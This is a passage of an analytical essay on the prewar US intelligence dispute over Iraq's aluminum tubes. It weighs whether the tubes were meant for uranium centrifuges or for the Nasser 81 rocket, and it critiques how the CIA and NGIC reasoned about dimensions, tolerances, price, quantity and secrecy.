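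Even complete success in the CIA's tests would not have ended the dispute, because DOE and the IAEA had already accepted from engineering calculations that a well-made tube of this alloy could spin fast enough. The failures were more informative, since they suggested that the samples were weaker than the calculations assumed. But too few samples ran to failure to show how much the metal and the machine each contributed. DOE's remark about flaws also applied only to the tubes tested, and a better batch might have performed better.

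Iraq had run its own tests by pressurizing tubes from the inside. The October estimate cited these tests as evidence for centrifuge use because the pressure strained the tube wall about as much as rotation would. DOE had already objected in its September note that engineers who build fast-spinning machinery test the material for strength, flaws and balance, typically by spinning it. A pressure test can show that the wall will hold, but not whether the tube will vibrate when spun, and vibration deformed the fastest-spun of the CIA's own samples.

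### How many machines a bomb would take

Specialists at Oak Ridge concluded that a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminum rotor could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq's prewar prototype, built with help from German engineers, had a carbon-fiber rotor and four to five times the separative capacity, the amount of enrichment work one machine can do in a given time. The metal explains part of the gap because, according to DOE, 7075-T6 aluminum performs about half as well as the materials Iraq had moved on to. The aluminum machine's small size presumably explains much of the rest. Its rotor was about half as wide as the prototype's, and DOE knew of no production plant that used machines that narrow.

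DOE estimated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of these machines to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon a year. If the prototype was four to five times better, about 2,000 to 3,500 machines like it could have made the same amount.

The October 2002 estimate gives a different number, 25,000 machines for two weapons a year. Writers often attribute it to the CIA, but according to *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the declassified summary, all the agencies agreed on it. That is 12,500 machines per weapon, in the middle of DOE's range. A CIA paper put the requirement at about 10,000 for one weapon a year, and DOE elsewhere gave a figure of more than 12,000 to 16,000. Small differences in the assumed losses, speeds or uranium per weapon would account for that spread. The two camps therefore largely agreed on how productive the machine would be, but disagreed about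 whether anyone would choose to build it.

Leaks could have greatly increased the number of machines needed. Some experts cited by Albright thought that such a narrow machine would lose more uranium hexafluoride from the top of the rotor than Iraq's earlier designs did. Using calculations by E. von Halle, a retired enrichment specialist from Oak Ridge, Albright estimated that a loss rate of 0.1 percent would raise the requirement from 25,000 machines to about 43,000, and a rate of 0.2 percent would raise it to more than 65,000.

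DOE calculated that the tubes Iraq was seeking would be enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. Each tube would yield two short rotors, so an order of 60,000 tubes would supply 120,000 centrifuges. A plant of that size could make 170 to 260 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for eight to ten weapons. No country building a bomb in secret had ever run a plant close to that size. DOE knew of only two operators with more than 10,000 centrifuges, Russia and the European company Urenco.

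Iraq would also have needed many parts besides rotors. According to Albright, 25,000 centrifuges would require 25,000 outer casings, 50,000 bearings and 50,000 end caps, many of them made of materials that Iraq could not lawfully import. US intelligence saw no sign of purchases on that scale. The agencies had few sources inside Iraq and could have missed some purchases, but they had detected Iraq's efforts to buy tubes without much difficulty, and Albright reasonably expected them to notice at least some of its efforts to buy the other parts.

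### Whether Iraq would have settled for such a machine

CIA analysts granted that the old designs were far from ideal but replied that Iraq would probably build the machines it was able to build, even if better designs existed. Its better machines had depended on foreign help. Iraq had imported 30 carbon-fiber rotors because it could not make them, and of the roughly 60 maraging steel rotors it made itself, only four passed inspection for size. The aluminum-rotor machines were the only ones it had built without extensive outside help.

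Iraq had pursued an outdated enrichment method before. Until 1991 it put great effort into electromagnetic separation, an old method that sorts uranium atoms with large magnets and that other countries had dropped as inefficient. The CIA cited this precedent in its first report on the tubes, in April 2001, but conceded that aluminum centrifuges would be a step backward for Iraq. The DIA's analysts argued more broadly in the MID supplement that Iraq wanted highly enriched uranium whatever the level of technology.

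This was the CIA's best argument, because it explains why a centrifuge program might order a tube poorly suited to the job. If its engineers couldn't get anything better, the poor fit is much weaker evidence about who placed the order.

DOE answered that Iraq did have an alternative. It had a full set of drawings for the carbon-fiber machine, and had built two and got one running before the war. DOE expected a revived program to start with that design. This answer doesn't explain where Iraq would have found new carbon-fiber rotors under sanctions. But the aluminum design would also have depended on foreign suppliers, because Iraq could not make the tubes itself and had to look for them abroad in secret.

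DOE had a stronger argument about Iraq's record with aluminum. Iraq's Beams-type centrifuge had shaken badly, leaked at the seals, used too much power and never come near its intended speed. Iraq gave it up in 1989 without ever putting uranium gas through it. Nobody else had made Beams machines work together in a cascade. Iraq had known that electromagnetic separation, though wasteful, would work, because the United States had used it to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Iraq had no such assurance about a rotor made from these tubes. DOE thought Iraq would have to repeat its whole development program with a new diameter and material. The DIA estimated that a cascade that could supply a weapon would take five to seven years. DOE believed that even a small cascade, making a few grams of highly enriched uranium, would take much longer.

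Other specialists mostly agreed with DOE. Houston Wood, a centrifuge expert at the University of Virginia, studied the question independently in 2001 at the request of colleagues at Oak Ridge and also thought the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. After the invasion, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, told the Iraq Survey Group that making a rotor from the tubes was possible but impractical. He had an obvious interest in denying a program, but experts without that interest held the same technical opinion. The group also learned that Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminum shafts 120 mm in diameter, imported before the sanctions. Rotors made from the shafts would have been wider than the tubes and better suited to a centrifuge, but Iraq was using the shafts in its rocket program.

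The CIA did find experienced centrifuge builders who agreed with it. In September 2002 it gave its material to a "red team" of outside experts. They judged the tubes "more suited for nuclear use than for anything else", according to a passage that National Review reprinted from the memoir of George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time. The team delivered its paper a day after receiving the documents, and one member later told Senate investigators that they could not tell which centrifuge design Iraq had in mind. The judgment also compared use in centrifuges with use in rockets, and DOE's analysts said that the CIA had not given the team the rocket data it needed.

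## Whether the tubes fitted Iraq's rockets

The CIA's red team called the tubes more suited to nuclear use than to anything else, a claim that depended partly on how well they suited rockets. A tube poorly suited to centrifuges might still be meant for them if it suits rockets even less. To judge what the buyer of a dual-use item intends, an analyst therefore has to examine the ordinary use as closely as the controlled one. For tubes like these, that means finding out which rockets the buyer makes, not just whether the tubes suit rockets in general.

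On April 11, 2001, DOE analysts suggested that the tubes might be launch tubes for shoulder-fired anti-armor weapons or casings for tactical rockets, but said they knew of no Iraqi use that matched the specifications exactly. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), DOE reported on May 9 that UN inspectors had already seen tubes of the same diameter and wall thickness at an Iraqi arms factory, where officials said they were for 81 mm rockets.

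### The Medusa and its Iraqi copy

The Iraqi rocket was a copy of the Medusa, an unguided Italian rocket that aircraft fire at targets on the ground. Albright writes that Iraq bought more than 100,000 Medusas from the Italian company SNIA BPD in 1985, through Jordan's defense ministry, and fired most of them from helicopters in its war with Iran. An army aviation officer proposed building the rocket in Iraq because the imports cost too much. The Iraq Survey Group was told that Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and later the head of the arms commission, approved the idea around 1984. Albright dates the decision to 1986.

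The Iraqis had no drawings of the Medusa, so in 1987 they measured its parts to work out specifications and tolerances. They wanted a weapon that infantry could fire from the ground, but they kept the Italian motor tube. They called the copy the Nasser 81 (spelled Nassr in some documents), and the Nasser State Establishment, a military factory complex near Baghdad, made it. For the motors, Iraq bought 160,000 raw tubes from European suppliers. These were 900 mm long and had to be trimmed slightly to match the Medusa's 868 mm.

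DOE's technical note of September 2002 describes large-scale rocket manufacture since the 1980s, while Albright writes that Iraq had made only tentative progress when the Gulf War halted the work. Tens of thousands of tubes lay outdoors in wooden boxes for years without a protective coating, and they corroded. When Iraq revived the rocket program after the inspectors left in 1998, it found that many of the tubes had deep pits and failed pressure tests, and that rockets made from damaged tubes could jam in the launcher. It salvaged fewer than 20,000 of the original 160,000 tubes, and by the end of 2002 it had about 7,000 good ones left.

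Iraq also had launchers that needed rockets. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who took over the arms commission in 1997, told the Iraq Survey Group that the army received some launchers soon after he arrived and that the defense minister's requests obliged him to supply rockets for them. Huwaysh contradicted other witnesses on several points, but a shortage of usable tubes is well documented and would explain a new order even if Iraq had no nuclear program.

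### What inspectors already knew

Iraq declared the stock of 160,000 tubes after the 1991 war. In 1996 it declared the roughly 66,000 remaining tubes for the Nasser 81, and four years later it asked a Baghdad trader for 60,000 more. The table compares the tubes that Jordan seized with the older stock, the Italian original and the Mark 66 motor of the American Hydra 70 helicopter rocket.

| | Tubes seized in Jordan | Nasser 81 tubes, bought in the 1980s | Medusa motor tube | Mark 66 motor tube |
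|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alloy | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 81 mm | 70 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 66.4 mm |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm, cut to 868 mm | 868 mm | 916 mm |

The seized tubes match the Nasser 81 stock in every row. DOE's May 2001 paper gave the older tubes' length as 800 mm, but the IAEA later told Senate investigators that it believed this was a typing error.

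Until early 2003, only Iraq's word supported the match in alloy. The IAEA had not tested the 81 mm tubes in 1996, because it assumed Iraq would not volunteer tubes for international control unless they were made of the restricted metal. That assumption was sensible, since declaring the tubes brought Iraq only extra supervision. Joe, the CIA's centrifuge analyst, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that inspectors had tested tubes from the factory and found no high-strength aluminum. DOE and the IAEA replied that the inspectors had tested other tubes. The IAEA finally tested the old 81 mm tubes after the dispute became public in the autumn of 2002, and found that they were 7075-T6, as Iraq had declared. The US government learned of the result in February 2003. An analyst writing in 2002 could have called the alloy unconfirmed, but the diameter and wall thickness already pointed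 to a known Iraqi rocket.

### The judgment of the Army's rocket experts

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC) was the agency best placed to notice this, but it gave the CIA its strongest support. In November 2001 an NGIC analyst and a nuclear analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote the intelligence digest supplement that called conventional military uses unlikely. They accepted that 7075-T6 could suit small rocket motors, but objected that the tubes' thickness and weight made them "poor choices for rocket motor bodies", since the walls were roughly twice as thick as those of the small rocket motors the analysts knew. They also thought the tolerances were excessively tight.

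By the standard of American rockets, the objection to the wall was reasonable. Gas pressure stretches the wall of a motor tube around its circumference, and for a thin wall the stress is approximately

stress = gas pressure × inner radius ÷ wall thickness

At equal pressure, the wall of an Iraqi tube would carry only about 60 percent of the stress in a Mark 66 wall. That extra margin adds weight. An Iraqi tube contains about twice as much metal per unit of length as a Mark 66 tube, so an American engineer who did not know its history could fairly have called it heavy.

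Iraq, however, had copied the Medusa, which had a 3.3 mm wall, rather than an American rocket. Levi likewise points out that the tubes differed from those in American rockets but were identical to those in rockets Iraq had used for more than a decade. NGIC had shown that the tubes would be a poor choice for a new rocket designed along American lines, but Iraq needed parts for an existing design. About a year before the war, its engineers considered steel bodies for the Nasser 81 but gave up the idea because it would have required major changes to the rocket.

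NGIC's two main rocket analysts said afterwards that they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81. When NGIC called the tubes' tolerances excessive, it did not know the tolerances of that rocket, the Medusa or comparable American rockets. One analyst told Senate investigators that he had not known what the Medusa was made of, had read none of DOE's papers and had never spoken to DOE's analysts. He knew DOE's position only from the CIA and the DIA, which both rejected it. He also did not know that Iraq had once held 160,000 such tubes. The NGIC analysts said that DOE's reports had not reached them and that they had no access to the IAEA's information. One expert Albright interviewed blamed the CIA for giving NGIC an incomplete picture. But NGIC's job was to know foreign rockets, and the IAEA's earlier catalogs of Iraqi weapons had mentioned the Nasser 81.

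NGIC also hardened its position. In 2001 it had accepted the alloy, but by September 2002 it was citing the tubes' material and tolerances as reasons to think them "highly unlikely" to be for rocket motors. The October 2002 estimate printed that judgment in a separate box. The same box mentioned that inspectors had found tubes of apparently similar dimensions in Iraq, which Iraq had said were 7075-T6 tubes for the Nasser 81. This was the main evidence against NGIC's conclusion, but the estimate drew no inference from it.

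In a written answer to the Senate committee after the war, NGIC conceded that the tubes' alloy was not unusual in unguided rockets. It said that light rockets first developed for aircraft "typically use 7075-T6 aluminum for the motor casing" because it is strong for its weight. Pentagon engineers who worked on the Mark 66 called high-strength aluminum the material of choice for cheap rockets around the world. They said that thirteen other countries built the Mark 66 with the same alloy. Russia used it in its own rockets, and Switzerland used it in a version of the Medusa. There was little evidence for the CIA's idea that a rocket builder would have chosen a weaker 6000-series aluminum, and Albright notes that the Nasser 81's tube already operated near the limit of the stronger metal.

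NGIC's written answer, as the committee quotes it, does not address wall thickness. The objection about wall thickness does not hold, given the dimensions of the Medusa and the Nasser 81 rockets.

NGIC's mistake mattered because others relied on it. The CIA's analysts were not rocket specialists, and the verdict from NGIC, the government's experts on conventional weapons, made them more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA quoted the verdict in its long paper of September 2002 and gave NGIC's analysis to the red team, which cited it in reporting that the tubes seemed wrong for rocket motors. The CIA's paper, the red team's report and the October estimate all drew on NGIC, but someone who read all three might have thought that several groups of experts had independently ruled out rockets.

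### The rocket missing from the comparison

The CIA could have checked NGIC's verdict against the specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket. One of its officers suggested obtaining the rocket's exact dimensions and specifications to see whether the tubes might be meant for rockets. In early September 2002 the agency rejected the request, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges and did not need the information. Neither the CIA nor the DIA obtained the specifications until well after the invasion.

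Joe, however, told Senate investigators that he had tried twice to get data on the Medusa from the foreign government concerned and had received nothing. One of the Pentagon's rocket engineers recalled telling CIA analysts in January 2003 to ask that government about its rockets, and being told this was "not an option". The analyst denied that the engineers had suggested it. These accounts could all be partly true, since an agency can refuse one officer's request after another officer has tried and failed. But failed attempts to get the data would have been a reason for caution about the rocket explanation, and the CIA did not treat them as one.

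The CIA did not need the Medusa data to compare the basic dimensions. DOE had published those of Iraq's own rocket tubes in August 2001, but the CIA still left them out. The October 2002 estimate included a table that Joe had first prepared for his presentations. It listed the length, diameters and wall thickness of Iraq's old aluminum rotor, a Beams rotor and a range of Zippe rotors, but had no column for the rocket. When the Senate committee drew up what it considered a more accurate table, it put the tubes that Iraq had declared for rockets in 1996 in the first column.

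Joe left the rocket out again on January 22, 2003, when he briefed the IAEA in Vienna. Albright reports that Joe had the rocket's figures by then, and that the CIA ignored corrections DOE had sent to the briefing. A DOE expert who reviewed the briefing called part of it intellectually dishonest. In the CIA's defense, the written slides claimed only that the tubes suited rockets badly and were much more likely to be for centrifuges, not that they could not be for rockets, but the slides gave the audience no way to check this. Senior officials in Washington also saw the table and, according to one participant, were unlikely to realize what was missing. In 2002 a senior Pentagon official who knew nuclear weapons well heard that the tubes were the perfect size for centrifuges and fitted no known Iraqi rocket. He concluded that the rocket explanation was bogus, which would have been reasonable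 if the second claim had been true.

The CIA erred by counting the properties that matched centrifuges without checking how well the same properties matched rockets. As with the breach of sanctions, a measurement favors centrifuges only if it is more probable under that use than under rockets. The best match with a centrifuge was the inner diameter, which was within 0.2 mm of one of Zippe's rotors. But someone ordering new tubes for the Nasser 81 would ask for exactly 74.4 mm, so that figure was almost certain if the tubes were for rockets. The inner diameter could therefore at best leave the odds unchanged, and only if a centrifuge engineer were equally certain to choose 74.4 mm.

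The wall thickness is worse for the centrifuge theory. Assume, generously, that one centrifuge buyer in ten would have ordered a 3.3 mm wall. Nearly every buyer of Nasser 81 tubes would have ordered one, so the measurement is about ten times as probable if the tubes were for rockets. An analyst could not simply multiply such figures across all the dimensions, because an engineer chooses a tube's diameter and wall together. Still, none of the basic dimensions could favor centrifuges once the rocket was included in the comparison. The CIA's remaining technical argument had to rest on how the new orders differed from the old stock, chiefly in their tighter tolerances.

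### The suspicion that the rockets were a cover story

The CIA's side replied that Iraq wanted people to notice the exact match. Iraq had hidden a nuclear program before, and its agents had lied about this order with the story about car parts. NGIC dismissed the rocket explanation as "a poorly disguised cover story", reasoning that Iraq was offering it because it knew its nuclear plans for the tubes had been discovered.

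NGIC's reasoning does not fit the dates, because Iraq told inspectors about the rockets in 1996, before there was a new order to explain or a seizure to react to.

A more careful version of the argument is that Iraq could have hidden a purchase of centrifuge rotor stock in its real rocket program, which already used strong aluminum tubes. Iraq could have ordered tubes to the rocket's dimensions and diverted some of them. The dimensions would match the rocket exactly either way, so they cannot refute this theory.

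The theory is still improbable for other reasons. Iraq's centrifuge engineers would have had to build their machine around a diameter and wall thickness that Italian rocket designers had chosen, and they would have gained little from the disguise, because sanctions also barred Iraq from importing rocket parts. Jafar, the former head of Iraq's enrichment work, told the Iraq Survey Group that rockets would not have been a very useful cover, because Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind. The traders apparently saw the same problem, since they told the supplier that the tubes were for cars and did not mention rockets. The Washington Post reported in January 2003 that the tubes were inscribed with text that included the word "rocket", which would have undermined the car story if a customs officer had read it. The rocket explanation might have been more useful with UN inspectors, but none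 were in Iraq when it placed the order in 2000.

Iraq's record of deception was a good reason to verify its declaration, but it did not justify leaving the rocket out of the comparison. Nobody can judge whether a stated use is a pretense without examining the evidence for it. If analysts treat every sign of rockets as a sign of deception too, no evidence of rocket use can count against centrifuges.

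When the IAEA returned to Iraq, it confirmed that the rocket program was real: it found workers making propellant and warheads for the Nasser 81, and a spot check turned up 13,000 finished rockets. It found no evidence that Iraq had diverted any of the original 160,000 tubes to centrifuges. These findings were weaker evidence of Iraq's plans for the new tubes, since Iraq had not yet received any that it could divert.

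An Iraqi order for tubes that could not fit the rocket would have been better evidence of a hidden purpose. US intelligence had a report that someone had asked a potential supplier for tubes 84 mm in diameter, which were too wide for the Nasser 81 and slightly better for a centrifuge. The Iraq Survey Group investigated the report after the war and found no clear indication that the request had come from Iraq.

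## Tolerances, coating, price, quantity and secrecy as signs of purpose

The tubes' basic dimensions no longer favored centrifuges once they were compared with the rocket's, so the CIA's case came to rest on indirect signs: fine tolerances, a protective coating, a high price, a very large order and secrecy. Colin Powell presented part of this argument to the Security Council in February 2003. He found it odd that the tubes had tolerances far stricter than the United States requires for comparable rockets. He also described successive batches made to higher and higher specifications, the latest of them anodized and very smooth inside and out, and asked why Iraq would take such trouble over something that would soon be "blown into shrapnel".

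Powell was describing over-specification, which means asking for tighter tolerances or better material than the stated use needs. It is a reasonable sign to look for, since the buyer may have another product in mind. The buyer may also have misjudged what the stated product needs, or have little reason to limit costs because someone else is paying.

### Five versions of one order

Albright recounts that when inspectors returned to Baghdad, they found five versions of the tube order in the purchasing records. Barak's version of 2000 was a typed sheet with handwritten notes. Its tolerances on outer diameter and wall thickness were tighter than those of the 1980s order, and it added a limit on roundness. The later requests through TT S.A., the Indian firm's Dubai branch, tightened several figures again, added a limit on straightness and required surfaces free of scratches. But they loosened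 the tolerance on wall thickness from ten times as strict as the 1980s figure to five times as strict, doubling the deviation Iraq would accept.

The IAEA explained the changes to the Security Council on March 7, 2003, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Iraq had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. Its first attempts to copy them had little success, the project stalled for long periods, and several committees took it up, each changing the specifications. Measuring a few finished rockets shows their size but not how much deviation the Italian designers allowed, so Iraq's original tolerances were partly guesswork.

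Inspectors also found the engineer who had set the later tolerances. He told them that a rocket had stuck in its launch tube during a test firing and blown up. He worried that a flawed tube would swell when fired and jam, and he also wanted to make the rocket more accurate.

The committee behind most of the changes had 17 members, according to *Nuclear*, the volume of the Iraq Survey Group's postwar 2004 report that deals with the tubes. Huwaysh set it up in 2000 to set the rocket's final specifications, and Abd al-Baqi Rashid Shiya, who ran the company that made the rocket, led it. By September the committee had concluded that the rockets flew inconsistently partly because they differed too much in weight. The lead design engineer wanted finished rockets, which weighed 8.5 kg, to vary by no more than 300 grams. He allotted half of that to the metal parts, and the committee allowed the motor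 tube only 30 grams.

The table gives the sizes that each specification allowed.

| | Italian original | Tubes imported in the late 1980s | Specification after 2000 | Tubes made in Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter | 81.0 to 81.4 mm | 80.8 to 81.2 mm | 80.9 to 81.0 mm | 80.9 to 81.2 mm; up to 82.1 mm near the ends |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 to 74.9 mm | 74.1 to 74.5 mm | 74.4 to 74.5 mm | 74.4 to 74.6 mm |
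| Finished length | 867 to 868 mm | 868 to 870 mm | 867.7 to 868.3 mm | 868.7 to 869.3 mm |

The new limits on diameter follow closely from the limit on weight. Given the alloy's density, the heaviest tube allowed after 2000 would weigh about 60 grams more than the lightest, or 30 grams either side of the midpoint. Under the 1980s limits, the difference would be about 240 grams. The Iraqi rocket drawings also give the 30-gram limit beside the diameters, so the evidence for it does not depend on what officials remembered after the war. An engineer choosing diameters for a centrifuge would have been unlikely to choose ones that fit a rocket's weight limit so well.

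The tolerances may still have been poor engineering. Baqi blamed the rocket's scatter on poor alignment of the nozzle, propellant and motor case. Another source in the program blamed the conversion from a helicopter weapon, which made the rocket leave the launcher slowly and with too little spin. The propellant also burned inconsistently, because Iraq had changed its recipe in the late 1980s to make it last longer in storage. By one account, Huwaysh wanted results quickly, and the committee tightened some figures simply because it assumed this would help. By another, members did it to look effective.

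The factory then added its own margin by asking for an eccentricity of no more than 0.05 mm, although 0.1 mm would reportedly have been enough. Eccentricity is the amount by which the bore is off center, which makes the wall thicker on one side. The lead production engineer feared that military inspectors would reject the finished tubes and that he would have to pay for them. Barak, the first trader, had already left the country because of the prospect of such a debt.

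So the CIA was at least partly right that the tubes were over-specified. Powell was also right that American rockets had looser tolerances, since those of the US Navy's Hydra 70 resemble the ones in Iraq's looser order from the 1980s. But rocket engineers could have a reason to tighten them. Navy engineers trying to reduce the Hydra's scatter considered stricter tolerances for the rear part of the tube, then decided that making the rocket spin faster would work better and cost less. A Navy researcher told Albright that tighter tolerances would have improved accuracy too.

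### How much a tight tolerance could prove

An analyst can weigh the tubes' tolerances in the same way as the breach of sanctions, by dividing the probability of such tolerances if the tubes are for centrifuges by their probability if the tubes are for rockets. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio.

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Of 400 orders for tubes like Iraq's, 100 are for centrifuges and 300 are for rockets. Very tight tolerances appear in 60 percent of the centrifuge orders but only 10 percent of the rocket orders. The orders with tight tolerances therefore include 60 for centrifuges and 30 for rockets. The likelihood ratio is six, and the odds have moved from three to one for rockets to two to one for centrifuges.

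Now suppose that the tubes and the centrifuge builders stay the same, but the rocket builders work under a boss like Huwaysh and 60 of every 100 of them ask for tight tolerances too. The orders with tight tolerances are now 60 for centrifuges and 180 for rockets. The likelihood ratio is one, so the odds are still three to one for rockets.

The CIA argued that a rocket did not need such tolerances, but the ratio depends on how often a rocket builder would ask for them anyway, which varies with the builder's habits. Albright notes that in the 1980s Iraqi technicians had often over-specified precision parts ordered abroad, and had even put tolerances on dimensions that did not need them. An analyst who knew this would have expected some excess precision in any Iraqi order.

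The tight tolerances also fit a centrifuge less well than the CIA supposed. Its analyst Joe had proposed thinning the tube wall from 3.3 mm to 1 mm, which would remove much of the precision Iraq was paying the mill for. One expert asked why Iraq would keep improving tolerances on tubes it would have to machine anyway. The precision would matter more if Iraq meant to spin the tubes without thinning the walls. A CIA official suggested this to the press in early 2003, but the agency did not repeat the suggestion.

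The CIA had also settled on centrifuges before tolerances became part of the argument. The tubes seized in Jordan were rough inside, and their tolerances were looser than those in the later orders. Joe did not mention tightening tolerances when he briefed the IAEA in July 2001. Yet the memoir passage reprinted in National Review describes the seized tubes as having "extraordinary tight tolerances". If rough tubes count as centrifuge parts and smoother ones count as stronger evidence of centrifuges, the finish does little to distinguish the two uses. A DOE expert told Albright that tolerances are generally a poor guide to an object's purpose and that dimensions are a better one.

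### The coating and the packing

The DIA had thought the anodized coating would protect a rotor against uranium hexafluoride. DOE disputed this, and Zippe went further, saying that fluorine would strip the coating off.

Iraq's records and witnesses gave a plainer reason for the coating. The tubes bought in the 1980s had none, because Iraq planned to protect them after machining and thought doing so earlier would waste money. They corroded outdoors. Huwaysh saw them on a factory visit in 1998 and was reportedly furious. Sami Ibrahim, of Baghdad's University of Technology, investigated and blamed the way workers had stacked the tubes on their sides, touching one another. He noticed that other uncoated tubes of the same alloy had stood upright outdoors at the site since 1989 with nylon mesh between them, and he based his advice on that storage method.

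The later orders therefore required sellers to ship the tubes upright. The IAEA suspected that Iraq was worried about rainwater that could not drain from tubes lying on their sides. Fear that the tubes would bend seemed a less likely reason, because the IAEA found that finished rockets, with their heavy warheads, lay flat in boxes that supported them at only two narrow points.

Rockets can spend years in storage before they are fired, which Powell did not account for in his remark about shrapnel. Iraq was making about 10,000 rockets a year, so some tubes in an order of 60,000 would have been stored for a long time. Even a small corrosion pit can make a motor fail and kill the person launching the rocket. Iraq had to coat the ends of the tubes again after cutting threads into them, but this was still cheaper than losing tubes to corrosion. Rockets need some kind of protection, but not necessarily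 this coating. The American Mark 66 motor, for example, is painted white.

Bashir Ibrahim, the middleman in Amman, had asked for a chromate finish in the first order, and the mill had anodized the tubes that Jordan seized, so the coating was not the late refinement that Powell's account of the "latest batch" implied. If the coating was evidence for either use, it was evidence for rockets, because a rotor maker would have had to shave it off.

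### The price

The CIA said Iraq was prepared to pay a "super price" for the tubes. According to Albright, briefers told Powell that unnecessarily strict specifications had made the tubes more expensive without making them more useful for rockets, and this argument reportedly helped persuade him.

The purchase records did not support the claim. Barak's fixed price was about $15 a tube, and Al Najah's later estimate of how many tubes his money would buy implies a price of just under $17. Albright says the price rose by a few dollars a tube between the two sets of orders, and that both prices were comparable to what Iraq had paid in the 1980s. Choosing 7075 aluminum over a weaker alloy added about 30 percent to the cost of a tube, but the tube was a small part of the cost of a finished rocket. The engineer who tightened the tolerances was not responsible for the overall budget, so he had little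 reason to limit the extra cost.

Price can be a good sign of purpose when the ordinary use calls for something much cheaper. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes a German trial over aluminum tubes, less than 12 mm across, made by Piffl's company. They were blanks for scoops, the bent tubes that draw gas out of a centrifuge. Each cost about 20 marks, far more than a blank for a pen would cost. The court did not have to rely on price, since a centrifuge expert could also testify about the design drawing. It ruled that the blanks were already centrifuge components before anyone bent them into shape.

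There was no separate, ordinary price to compare with what Iraq paid for the tubes, because the rocket used the same alloy in the same size. The price was also partly a result of the strict tolerances, so an analyst who counted the tolerances and the higher price as separate signs of a centrifuge was counting the same decision twice.

### The quantity

CIA analysts saw an order for tens of thousands of tubes as evidence that Iraq was about to build an enormous centrifuge plant. Analysts at DOE, the State Department and the IAEA thought the order was far too large for that. If each tube made two rotors, the 25,000 centrifuges in the October 2002 estimate would use 12,500 tubes, about a fifth of Barak's order and a ninth of the 114,000 that Iraq later wanted.

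A centrifuge program might have ordered extra tubes to allow for failures. Only four of Iraq's roughly 60 steel rotors had passed inspection. At that rate, 60,000 aluminum tubes would yield about 8,000 good rotors, fewer than DOE estimated were needed to produce one weapon a year. The comparison is rough because the steel rotors were a different product made by a different method, but it shows why the size of the order alone could not rule out centrifuges.

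At its 2001 production rate, the rocket program would have used up 60,000 tubes in about six years and 114,000 in more than eleven. Either stock would have been large, but smaller than the 160,000 tubes Iraq had bought for the same rocket in the 1980s. The quantity is therefore consistent with how the program had bought tubes before. Anyone who argues that the tubes were for centrifuges has to explain both the surplus and the lack of matching orders for bearings, casings and end caps.

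### The secrecy

Iraq had to evade the UN to import the tubes for either use, so buying them illicitly did not show which use it intended, though the care it took to hide the purchases might have. Powell spoke of "repeated covert attempts" to buy tubes from 11 countries, and some of what inspectors later found did look covert. Muntasir Awni, who owned Al Najah, signed his messages "Abu Arjun", a code name he had chosen. The first middleman had invented a Canadian car-parts firm.

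Yet Awni faxed the exact dimensions and tolerances from Baghdad to Dubai. He told inspectors that when he used a courier, it was for convenience, and that he was free to pass the specifications on. His papers had no security markings. Traders sometimes posted the tenders on aluminum industry websites, where anyone could bid. Awni also said his clients cared far more about another of his contracts, for a plant to make ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket propellant.

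Awni had reason to play down his part, but the faxes were evidence independent of his account. Before 1991 Iraq had bought centrifuge components in great secrecy and hidden much of what it was doing. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge program at the time, told Albright after the invasion that the security around the tubes was poor and that he would have organized it much better. Obeidi wanted to get his family out of Iraq, so he was not a disinterested witness. But he had just offered the Americans centrifuge parts and documents, including designs, that he had hidden from inspectors for years, which someone trying to conceal a centrifuge program would be unlikely to do.

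By seeking tubes in 11 countries, Iraq also gave each of their governments a chance to notice. A program that had to stay hidden until it could make a bomb would have had good reason to avoid that. The way Iraq went about buying the tubes is therefore probably the most informative of the five signs, and it is evidence for rockets rather than centrifuges.

### Evidence that did not fit the rocket account

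The rocket explanation also had problems, the most serious being that Iraq managed without the strict specifications. After the seizure in Jordan, Iraq asked Bashir Ibrahim, the middleman there, to find a machine for extruding tubes and the aluminum for it, but he refused because he thought the business too dangerous. In mid-2002 Huwaysh formed a new committee to study making tubes in Iraq. A press at Nasiriyah was too weak for the alloy. Two flow-forming machines, which stretch a short, thick tube into a longer, thinner one, worked better and, running continuously, produced about 50 tubes a day.

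These tubes did not meet the standard Iraq demanded of foreign mills. Their outer diameter could vary three times as much, and near the ends they could be more than a millimeter wider. Workers moved them in ordinary wooden boxes or stacked them, sometimes on their sides and touching. In late 2002 the lead production engineer nevertheless told Huwaysh that the tubes would not harm the rocket's performance. Rockets made from them passed flight tests, and the army approved the looser design in January 2003.

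Around this time, the same engineer gave a trading company in Syria the old, strict specifications for imported tubes. General Husam Amin, the official who dealt with the inspectors, reportedly grew nervous about pursuing goods on a nuclear control list and raised the matter with Huwaysh, but negotiations were still going on when the war began.

If tubes with looser tolerances flew well, the rockets had not needed strict ones, and the engineer's account of the jammed launcher is a weaker explanation than it seemed. The Iraq Survey Group acknowledged that this raised questions about the rocket explanation. It attributed the continued search for tubes abroad mainly to bureaucratic momentum. Huwaysh insisted on approving any change to the committee's design, and his staff feared being blamed if a modified rocket failed. Making tubes at home was slow and expensive, and war was approaching. The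 army had also approved the looser design so recently that the new drawings had probably not reached anyone dealing with foreign suppliers.

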